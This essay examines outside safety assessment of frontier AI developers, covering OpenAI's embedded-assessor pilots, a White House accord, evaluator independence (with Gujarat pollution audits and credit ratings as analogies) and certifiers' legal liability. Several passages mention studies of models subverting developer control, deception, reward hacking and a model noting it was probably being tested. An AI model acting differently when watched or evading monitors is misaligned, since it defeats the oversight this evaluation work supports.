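On 12 September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Anthropic had already made the same pledge.

Ten days later OpenAI published its principles for outside assessment. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wanted several assessors to examine different parts of its safety cases, from training to public release. They would check whether the evidence held up and whether staff had kept to the conditions in the safety case. They would also attack its safeguards with partial knowledge of how these worked. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.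 Time to fix a problem makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could use, but less so for a finding that the company's reasoning is poor. OpenAI could still fairly ask for time to reply to such a finding.

Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that on 29 September President Trump published the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and describes a four-point plan. The companies promised controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and enough authority for oversight staff to stop models from hacking into systems. They also promised outside assessment and an independent board committee to review internal reports on the controls.

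The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding". It also had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. The auditor has no date by which to finish, so a company could hire one in December, release a new model in February and receive the audit in June without missing a deadline.

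### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Two days after the signing, news came out that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. Jasmine Wang was a programme manager.

The three published a letter on 8 October, which Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, describes. They denied leaking concerns about Astra to the press and denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending METR's work or giving outside auditors much less access. Each also gave a separate account:

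- Korbak reported being told, orally and not in writing, that the reason was "the way I communicated with METR", and added: "Talking to METR was my job."
- Wang said OpenAI's reason was that Wang had opened an executive's email. By Wang's account, the company had granted that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on a request to remove it.
- Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

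OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", as reported in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specific reasons and did not link the dismissals to METR or Hugging Face.

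These accounts conflict less than they seem. An employee whose job is to talk to METR can still send it something that company policy forbids, and a company can enforce a policy more strictly against people it finds inconvenient. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which happened without seeing the messages and the policy.

The dismissals could make outside assessment harder whichever account is right. Employees who are unsure what they may tell assessors will probably tell them less, and assessors depend on employees to point out what the documents leave out. But OpenAI did not end its work with METR, one of the four organisations it chose in November.

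### What the embedded assessors agreed to

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They have quite different jobs.

Apollo Research has the broadest assignment. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months and assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. According to the OpenAI announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, the first stage includes access to selected released and unreleased models, and to training data, monitoring systems and some researchers.

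METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest.) OpenAI chose the run, and METR sets its own priorities within it. They have also provisionally agreed that METR will test OpenAI's monitoring.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project starting in early December. Transluce, a non-profit research organisation, will examine whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch behaviour such as deception and reward hacking. The project is an embedded methods review, though Transluce can also run some of its own tests.

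Goodfire studies the internal workings of models and will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That seems fair, and counting Goodfire as a fourth check on OpenAI's claims would be misleading.

#### What they may see and whom they may talk to

Transluce gets a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, as well as selected tests, many transcripts and documents from safety cases. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. OpenAI also has to approve each staff member Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce says the arrangement is "not comparable" to employee-level access.

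Conversations with staff are also limited. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches it, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. An employee worried about a particular manager might well decide not to approach Apollo. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack.

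OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can request an official statement about something they learned informally. A narrow scope also has practical reasons, since six people cannot examine a whole company in four months and OpenAI has secrets to protect. But these are reasons not to have promised employee-like access. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and thinks the assessors are well chosen, but he concludes that the pilots do not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord, which is less demanding than that pledge.

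#### What they may publish

The publication terms are better than those in the 2025 excerpts. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It may also explain the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency" and regards as essential. Under these terms, the security firm in the hospital example could at least have told readers that it was withholding something at OpenAI's request.

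Apollo plans two reports, one on what models are rewarded for in training and the other on testing, internal use and detection. It cannot publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Requiring confirmation or independent evidence protects OpenAI from published office gossip, but it could keep out a true and important account from someone with no documents to prove it.

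Transluce has editorial control over its report, subject to redactions, and will list what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. It cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. This restriction is awkward because one of the main arguments for embedding assessors was that such models may be dangerous before anyone outside the company knows about them.

The full version of Transluce's report will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a release over safety concerns. An assessor without the power to delay a release can therefore get its findings to people who have it.

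#### How Anthropic compares

Anthropic pledged employee-level access before OpenAI did, and NPR reported in November that Anthropic had said it would set up a programme to provide it. The company already had some experience with this kind of work, because by spring 2026 METR had carried out an embedded exercise there to find weaknesses in its defences. An Anthropic employee had proposed the exercise separately from METR's wider report on the four companies, and METR hoped to do something similar elsewhere.

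Anthropic's 2025 terms for interviews were more generous than those Apollo has now accepted at OpenAI. METR could contact Anthropic's volunteers and other employees privately, whereas Apollo has to involve OpenAI if an employee who is not on the approved list approaches it. OpenAI's newer terms are more generous on publication. OpenAI has agreed that an unfavourable finding is not in itself a reason for redaction, while METR had only an informal understanding in 2025 that Anthropic would not interfere with its conclusions. METR also could not publish Anthropic's answers to its checklist, though it did publish the questions and a detailed account of the process.

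#### Apollo's complaint

Less than three weeks after OpenAI announced the pilots, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the assessment. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

If Meinke is right, OpenAI's interpretation is hard to reconcile with its announcement, which referred to models in the plural and listed a claim about internal use. Evaluators can't learn how models behave in internal use by examining part of one model's training. OpenAI could point out that it had promised access only to "selected" models and had divided the work into two stages, so the assessment could still widen after a narrow start. That defence would be stronger if OpenAI committed to the rest of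 the work.

EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that OpenAI's limits on access could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Under the confidentiality clause in the 2025 "Supplier" excerpts, Apollo might have needed OpenAI's permission even to describe the dispute. Apollo's new right to explain these limits let it complain publicly while there was time to change the scope, but OpenAI still decides what Apollo may examine.

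## Independence when the assessed company chooses and pays

OpenAI chose Apollo Research as an assessor and can decide not to work with it again. Even an honest evaluator in that position may have reasons to soften its criticism.

An evaluator's independence depends on who selects it, who pays it, who controls its access, who can end the relationship, and what other business it has with the company it assesses. An evaluator can be independent in some of these respects but not others.

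| Evaluator | Who selects it | Who pays it | Who controls access | Who can end the relationship | Other shared business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial firm testing an unreleased model | The developer | The developer | The developer | Either side | Possibly consulting |
| METR testing an unreleased model | The developer, if METR agrees | METR's donors | The developer | Either side | Free use of models for METR's own research |
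| METR testing a public DeepSeek model | METR | METR's donors | Nobody | METR | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | The institute and the developer, by agreement | The British state | The developer | Either side | The government may buy the company's products or want its investment |
| Notified body under the AI Act | The provider | The provider | The law | The provider can go elsewhere next time | The Act forbids consultancy that could conflict |

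METR is most independent when it tests a public DeepSeek model, because it needs nothing from the company. But it also learns least about how the company trained the model, because it can't read the company's records or question its staff. By contrast, a company chooses and pays its notified body, but the law entitles that body to the documents.

A developer's control over access also affects people who have no agreement with that developer. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats, and some have called for a "safe harbour" to protect them.

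### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own assessors comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that changed this arrangement for some plants.

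Under the old system, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify firms that filed false reports. But these safeguards didn't stop plants from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

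The experiment covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that had to submit these audits. The researchers randomly put about half of them under a new system with four features:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund, raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
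- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Each visit had a one-in-five chance of being rechecked, so an auditor who faked the results of ten visits had about an 89% chance of having at least one of them rechecked.

The colleges also rechecked some plants audited under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particulate matter (dust and soot from boilers), and that 73% were just within it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The colleges found 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

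The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly one reading in twenty. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from more honest firms joining it. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39% of the particulate readings still fell just within the limit, compared with 14% in the rechecks.

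Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants accounted for the improvement, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits the regulator's behavior. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. The average fall shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped, because a few plants under the old system were very dirty.

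Duflo and colleagues tested the four features as a package, so they could not tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution at the plants under the new system rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began. This suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing.

Gujarat extended the reforms across the state in 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the research network behind the experiment, explains that software now assigns the auditors at random and that industry pays a fixed price. The plants therefore pay for their audits again, but they no longer choose the auditors.

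### What carries over to AI

A developer that picks and pays its evaluators has much the same leverage over them as the textile plants had over their auditors. But the experiment relied on a second person who could measure the same thing. Two engineers who sample the same drain should get similar results, whereas METR's own estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed enormously depending on how it counted cheating. A second evaluator could therefore disagree with METR without either being dishonest, and a bonus for matching the second evaluator might only lead evaluators to copy its methods.

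Rechecks could still work for narrower questions. A developer could keep the exact model version an evaluator tested, and another organisation could rerun a random fifth of the tests or rescore the transcripts. This would expose invented results and careless scoring, but it would not catch an evaluator that honestly ran tests that were too easy.

The Gujarat results are also a poor guide to how common dishonesty is among AI evaluators. Many of the auditors sold reports for less than the cost of the work, to clients who mainly wanted a document. METR, Apollo and the UK institute publish detailed findings under their own names and would lose a great deal if they were caught inventing data. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation may work better in a market with a few prominent firms, though they point out that reputation did not keep reporting reliable in American finance.

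The fall in emissions is even harder to apply to AI, because the Gujarat regulator could shut a plant down. More honest evaluations of AI models would have less effect where no authority can act on the results.

### Credit ratings

Credit-rating agencies, like AI evaluators, sell judgments about risk. They grade how likely a bond's issuer (the borrower) is to repay it, and they earn most of their income from issuers.

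Credit rating agencies used to charge investors rather than bond issuers. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and S&P did so in July 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's change. They found that Moody's ratings were higher while only Moody's charged issuers, and that the gap disappeared once S&P charged them too. S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, but only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. The average increase reduced the interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point, worth $51,000 a year in 1974.

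*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies became relatively better at predicting defaults after they began charging issuers, and reinterprets the higher ratings that followed as more informative. S&P may have been too harsh before, or issuers may have given it more information once they were paying. Both could be true alongside some favouritism, so the 1974 change is weaker evidence of corruption than it first appears.

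The evidence on agencies that sell other services to the issuers they rate is more worrying. In 2010 India began requiring rating agencies to disclose what issuers paid them, including for consulting. Baghai and Becker (2018), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, compared agencies that rated the same issuer in the same year. Those that also did consulting for the issuer rated it 0.3 notches higher on average (a notch is one step on the scale, such as from BBB- to BBB). The more an issuer paid for consulting, the higher its ratings tended to be. Consulting clients also defaulted more often than other issuers with the same rating, which would not be expected if the agencies had simply learned good news about them through consulting. The study was not a randomised experiment, but its results are difficult to explain without some favouritism.

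Returning to ratings paid for by investors might not solve the problem. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that investors' preferences can also bias ratings, although scrutiny from the company's own investors can counteract this. Someone who already owns a bond, for example, may not want an agency to downgrade it.

### Who pays for AI evaluations

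OpenAI offers its outside assessors cash, free use of its models or both. Its rule that payment never depends on the results is a sensible minimum. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators formed in December 2025, includes the same principle in its AEF-1 standard, which SecureBio helped to write and has adopted. But the rule covers only the current job. A small firm that earns half its income from OpenAI could still lose next year's contract if it writes an alarming report this year, and it knows this. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls the current funding of assessors "brittle and unsustainable", partly because so many of them are small enough to become dependent in this way.

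*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that audit firms avoid relying heavily on any one client. Other professions often cap one client's share of annual fees at 10% or 15%. The AI industry may have too few leading developers for such a cap. An evaluator that earned all its income equally from the six companies that signed the White House accord would get about 17% from each.

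Taxpayers fund public institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute, which has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, according to Brundage and colleagues. The institute doesn't need a developer's money, but it still needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model.

METR refuses payment from AI companies and relies mainly on donations. The UK institute is among its funders, and it earns some income from a contract to advise the EU's AI Office. In an earlier fundraising appeal, METR's founder, Barnes, wrote that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". At that time, METR would accept donations from AI company employees, other than senior decision-makers, as long as these made up less than half its funding. It has since barred donations from employees of the leading developers. It still uses the companies' free model access for its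 own research, so falling out with a developer could disrupt that research as well as the evaluation in question.

METR's own account shows that refusing payment does not secure independence. Although it took no money from them, METR let four companies leave its early 2026 assessment silently and made other concessions, partly to preserve good relations. A reader commented under METR's post that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That may be less true in the EU, where the Code of Practice normally requires outside tests, but a company there can still choose a different evaluator.

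Refusing payment still helps. If OpenAI stopped working with METR, METR could keep paying its staff and testing public models, while a firm that relied on OpenAI's fees might have to lay people off. METR has also publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning, so its wish for good relations has limits.

### Possible remedies

Random assignment prevents the company from choosing its evaluator or replacing one it dislikes. It would need somebody with the authority to assign evaluators and make developers admit them, and enough evaluators who can do the same job. SecureBio and METR, for example, are not interchangeable. A regulator could draw at random from several biology specialists, if several existed, and let each one stay for a few years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. The EU has taken a step in this direction for a few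 high-risk systems, where the Commission will choose the notified body, though the provider will still pay it.

With a pooled fund, developers would no longer pay their evaluators directly. Brundage and colleagues suggest the money could come from an industry levy, a fund run by a regulator, insurers, or businesses that use AI in sensitive work. Several of the co-authors work for evaluators that might benefit. Insurers have a good reason to want accurate risk estimates, but mainly for the harms they cover. A pool would do little if developers still chose who received the money, because evaluators would still compete to please them. Duflo and colleagues make the same point about paying auditors centrally without assigning them at random.

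Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on new payment models by the end of 2026. The White House accord instead leaves each company to hire its own auditor.

Cooling-off periods address one kind of business tie between evaluators and developers, the prospect of a job. An evaluator who hopes to join a developer may not want to embarrass it. A year's wait would reduce that temptation, but it would also exclude many of the people who understand these systems best. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees of a developer could work on narrow technical questions without leading the audit. A long wait before taking industry jobs might also make recruitment even harder for evaluators that already compete with AI companies for staff, as Barnes says METR does.

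Rotation limits how long an evaluator can benefit from pleasing the same client. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting, probably because an auditor known to be lenient could easily find another plant. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that rotation also requires each new evaluator to learn the developer's systems from the beginning. Apollo has only four months at OpenAI and could spend a good part of that time learning its systems.

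Disclosure tells readers which evaluators to be wary of, but it doesn't change any of the five parts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes it as particularly important while so few people have the necessary expertise. The Indian credit ratings are a reason not to expect too much from it. Baghai and Becker found favourable ratings even though the law required agencies to disclose the fees and the agencies did their consulting through separate subsidiaries. Disclosure may have reduced the bias, but it did not eliminate it.

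*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) is more optimistic about managing financial conflicts by disclosing them and having the person with the conflict stand aside. It considers political and ideological conflicts harder to identify and contain. For instance, an evaluator whose donors worry about catastrophe might be too ready to find danger. METR's mission is to help the world avoid catastrophic mistakes with AI, yet it has repeatedly concluded that particular models posed little risk, which is some evidence against such a bias.

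None of these remedies gives an evaluator better access. That requires a legal right, a stronger contract, or some way to penalise a developer for refusing. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company withholds information without a good reason. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends letting evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a company can't pass by withholding information. A similar rule could require a company that drops an evaluator midway to announce it and give its reasons.

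### Pressure on the choice of tests

Evaluators might also face less pressure if they didn't decide whether a system is safe. If METR reports only what a model can do, and OpenAI decides whether the risk is acceptable, OpenAI would seem to have less reason to pressure METR.

But in Gujarat, too, a regulator decided whether to punish a plant, and many of the readings that auditors sent it were false. Because the legal limit was a number, a false reading was enough to change the verdict. Rating agencies do not decide who buys a bond either, but the effect Baghai and Becker found was particularly large near important thresholds such as BBB-, the lowest rating at which Indian mutual funds may buy a company's debt.

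AI test results seldom determine a decision so directly. OpenAI can release a model even after rating it Critical, so it would gain less from a false score than a textile plant would from a false reading. It can also get a reassuring result from an honest evaluator by limiting the testing to three days, a small token budget or a single threat. Apollo's complaint that OpenAI narrowed its assessment is about this kind of pressure. An evaluator that wants to be invited back might also choose easier tests without being asked, and rerunning those tests would not reveal the problem.

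If evaluators don't decide whether a system is safe, they probably face less pressure over their results, but some of that pressure moves to the choice of tests. That would be an improvement if outsiders could see how the evaluator and the developer chose the tests. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures and criteria instead of only checking the ones a company has picked. Evaluators could also publish their plans before they start, along with anything the developer has refused. A regulator or a rival evaluator could then object to a missing test while there was still time to run it.

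## Who is liable when an assessed system causes harm

If nobody objects to a missing test and the system later hurts someone, the obvious defendant is the developer, and a new EU law makes developers easier to sue. Claims against the evaluators are much less certain. No court has yet decided whether an evaluator of AI systems owes anything to a person the system injures, so the best guides are cases about breast implants, company accounts, ships and a light aircraft.

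### Regulators, customers and strangers

A regulator may penalize an evaluator for breaking public rules. Under the AI Act, a notified body that neglects certain duties, such as staying independent of the companies it assesses, risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. It can also lose its designation. The fine goes to the state, so an injured person gets nothing from it. Voluntary evaluators such as METR have no regulator of this kind.

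A customer's rights come from its contract. If a developer pays for a security test and the testers carelessly skip half of it, the developer can claim whatever the contract allows. Contracts often cap the testers' liability, sometimes at the price of the work.

Someone harmed by the system who has no contract with the evaluator must seek compensation under *tort* law, the general rules on compensation for wrongful harm. A claim for carelessness usually requires a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm particular people. If the evaluator owed the injured person no such duty, it does not have to pay, however careless it was. Judges often also consider *reliance*, acting on what someone else has said. A bank that lends money after reading an auditor's report has relied on it, but a patient with a certified implant has probably never heard of the certifier.

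### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

The main test of a notified body's liability arose from a fraud at Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. In 1997 PIP hired the German company TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. TÜV's job was to assess PIP's quality system and, from 2004, the design file for its silicone implants. TÜV never tested the implants, and according to TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023), EU law did not require it to.

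The design file specified a gel from the American company NuSil. From October 2002 PIP filled many implants with an unauthorised gel instead. TÜV announced its audits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the unauthorised gel before the auditors arrived. French health inspectors found it in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation the same month. Health authorities in several countries advised women to have the implants removed as a precaution.

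PIP's insurance was nearly useless to the women. The policy paid out at most €3 million in total, or about €460 per victim, according to *Responsabilité de l'Etat et dispositifs médicaux*. Neumann's *Der Fall „TÜV Rheinland, Allianz“* explains that the policy also covered only damage in France, and that the EU's Court of Justice allowed this limit to stand in 2020. The women needed a defendant with money, such as TÜV.

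One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, received her implants in Germany in 2008. She claimed €40,000 from TÜV, arguing that a look at PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. The German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what EU law required of a notified body. The Court's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if there is evidence that a device may not comply, the body must take "all the steps necessary" to meet its own obligations, which include determining whether the certificate can remain valid. The Court added that notified bodies do this work to protect patients, but it left each country to decide when a patient can claim compensation for a careless check.

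#### Germany

In June 2017 the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, dismissed Schmitt's claim. According to Noerr's *PIP silicone breast implants*, the lower courts had held that TÜV had to inspect PIP's quality system but not the materials. The Bundesgerichtshof was bound by the finding that TÜV had breached no duty, so it left open whether a patient could ever sue a notified body.

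A German health insurer raised that question again when it claimed €50,287 from TÜV for further operations on 26 women. The Bundesgerichtshof's *Urteil VII ZR 151/18* (2020) first ruled out any claim under TÜV's contract with PIP. PIP had hired TÜV to get its implants onto the market, and there was no sign that the women had chosen them because of TÜV's work, which patients could not see. The judges also rejected the argument that the CE marking was a special seal of quality.

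The judges allowed a claim in tort because the medical device law made notified bodies partly responsible for protecting patients. In the European system, certification replaces a licence from a state authority, which might have to pay compensation if it were careless. The judges also worried that if only the manufacturer could sue, a notified body could lose money by being too strict but not by being too lax.

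In 2020 the Bundesgerichtshof sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether TÜV had been careless. TÜV reported in November 2023 that the last German claim had failed, after more than 240 decisions in its favour, and that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain had also rejected claims. Its statement does not mention the Bundesgerichtshof's ruling, which matters more for future cases because it allows patients to sue a notified body that neglected its duties.

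#### France

French courts applied the same EU rule and found TÜV at fault. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, according to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021). An appeal court disagreed, but in 2018 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, quashed the appeal court's decision. In February 2021 the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) became the first appeal court to hold TÜV liable.

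The evidence was in PIP's purchasing records. PIP bought no NuSil gel in 2004, yet it made about 20,000 of the implants that were supposed to contain it. It had deleted its purchases of the other gel from its database but had not falsified the NuSil figures. TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department in audits from November 2004 onwards.

In the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), the judges accepted that this was an obvious anomaly and justified an unannounced visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the gel only when they knew an audit was coming. Asking NuSil about its deliveries would also have shown that something was wrong.

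TÜV had argued that comparing gel purchases with implants was complex accounting, because PIP bought many materials for many products and the auditors would have had to allow for old stock and cancelled orders. This would be a reasonable defence if PIP had bought less gel than usual, but it's much weaker for a year in which PIP bought none. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) also correctly points out that the criminal courts treated TÜV as a victim of PIP's fraud, but a victim of fraud can still have been careless.

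The Cour de cassation upheld the finding of fault but not the order on damages. The Aix court had made TÜV pay damages for implants from April 2001 on, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed the discrepancy in November 2004. The Lyon appeal court had to reconsider the damages.

The compensation could be large. Three months before that ruling, an appeal court had ordered TÜV to pay 13 women an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* put the number of victims worldwide in the tens of thousands. At that average, 10,000 successful claims would cost about €166 million.

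#### When a notified body has to look harder

French and German law both now allow a patient to sue a careless notified body. The courts differed mainly over whether TÜV had been careless. The German courts that dismissed the claims focused on what a notified body must do when it has no reason for suspicion. The French courts found such a reason in records TÜV's auditors had already checked.

Under the French version of the rule, a notified body that has signs of non-compliance, even inconclusive ones, must examine the devices or the records of raw material purchases, or visit unannounced. It also can't excuse itself by saying it overlooked an obvious sign in something it checked.

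A comparable sign for the stadium software from Lyon would be a test report that describes night trials when the logs contain only daytime images. The notified body should then ask for the missing images or run the trials itself.

Other signs will be harder to interpret. Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning often mentioned that it was probably being tested. If a certified system did the same, a court would have to decide whether this suggested that the system might break the rules or only made the test less trustworthy. Software that behaves well only during tests creates much the same problem as a factory that hides the wrong gel before each audit, so a cautious notified body would investigate in either case.

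The French courts also found TÜV Rheinland France at fault, the sister company that worked on the audits as a subcontractor. A specialist firm that tests AI for a notified body may therefore face claims itself, even though the notified body is responsible for the firm's work.

### Lost money and physical injury

English and American courts have been reluctant to hold auditors liable for the financial losses of people who weren't their clients. The classic American case is *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931). The accountants Touche, Niven & Co. had certified that a rubber importer was worth more than $1 million when it was insolvent. They supplied 32 copies of the balance sheet, knowing that the importer would show them to lenders but not knowing which ones. A company called Ultramares relied on the balance sheet when it lent the importer money, and lost heavily.

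New York's highest court rejected the negligence claim. Its chief judge, Benjamin Cardozo, feared liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". One careless audit could ruin a firm, because the firm could not know how many people would read its report or how much money they would risk on it. But Cardozo let Ultramares pursue a fraud claim, since an auditor who claims to know something without having checked it may be committing fraud rather than making a mistake. The same reasoning could expose an AI evaluator to a fraud claim if it reported tests it had never run.

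The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, took a similar view in *Caparo v Dickman* (1990). Caparo had bought shares in Fidelity, an electrical goods company, and then taken it over. Fidelity's audited accounts showed a profit of £1.3 million, but Caparo said it had lost more than £400,000. The judges held that even though the auditors could have foreseen that investors would read the accounts, they owed Caparo no duty of care. The law required the audit so that shareholders could supervise the company's managers, but Caparo had used it to decide whether to buy.

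The purpose of a report therefore matters as much as its accuracy. METR wrote that its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 were not meant to verify compliance with Anthropic's thresholds. A bank that lost money after treating the results as a security check would struggle to win a claim against METR in an English court. Its case would be stronger if METR had written the report for the bank and knew what the bank wanted it for.

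These precedents are weaker when someone is physically hurt. In *Perrett v Collins* (1998), England's Court of Appeal held that an inspector who certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty of care to a passenger injured when it crashed. The duty did not depend on the passenger having read the certificate. The aircraft could not lawfully fly without it, so the inspector had real control over the danger.

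Inspectors do not always owe a duty, even when physical property is lost. In *Marc Rich v Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), a surveyor examined a cracked ship and recommended permanent repairs, but accepted temporary ones after the owners objected. The ship sank within days with cargo worth about $6 million. The House of Lords held that the surveyor's employer, a classification society (an organisation that inspects ships against safety rules), owed the cargo owners no duty, partly because shipping already had a system for dividing such losses between shipowners, cargo owners and insurers. The judges also feared that liability would make classification societies defensive and lead them, for example, to refuse to survey the riskiest ships. An AI evaluator could make the same argument, but it could not point to an equally settled system of insurance.

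### Whether a certifier shares a state's immunity

Certifiers often do work that a state would otherwise do, so a certifier might claim the immunity that generally protects a state from lawsuits in another country's courts. The Italian company Rina tried this after the *Al Salam Boccaccio '98*, a ferry it had inspected, sank in the Red Sea in 2006 and killed more than 1,000 people. The ferry sailed under the flag of Panama, which had delegated the certification to Rina. When survivors and relatives sued in Genoa, Rina argued that it shared Panama's immunity.

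The Court of Justice rejected the broad form of this argument in 2020, in case C-641/18. Rina had been paid under a commercial contract to check the ship against rules that others had written. A ship that lost its certificate could not sail, but the law imposed that consequence, not Rina. An Italian court could therefore hear the relatives' case unless it found that Rina had exercised public powers. The relatives would still have to prove that Rina had been careless.

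The same question could arise when a notified body assesses an AI system on the European Commission's behalf. Given *Rina*, an ordinary court would probably hear a claim against a notified body that only applied technical rules. But the AI Office is responsible for those assessments, so the notified body might argue that the claim should go to the EU instead.

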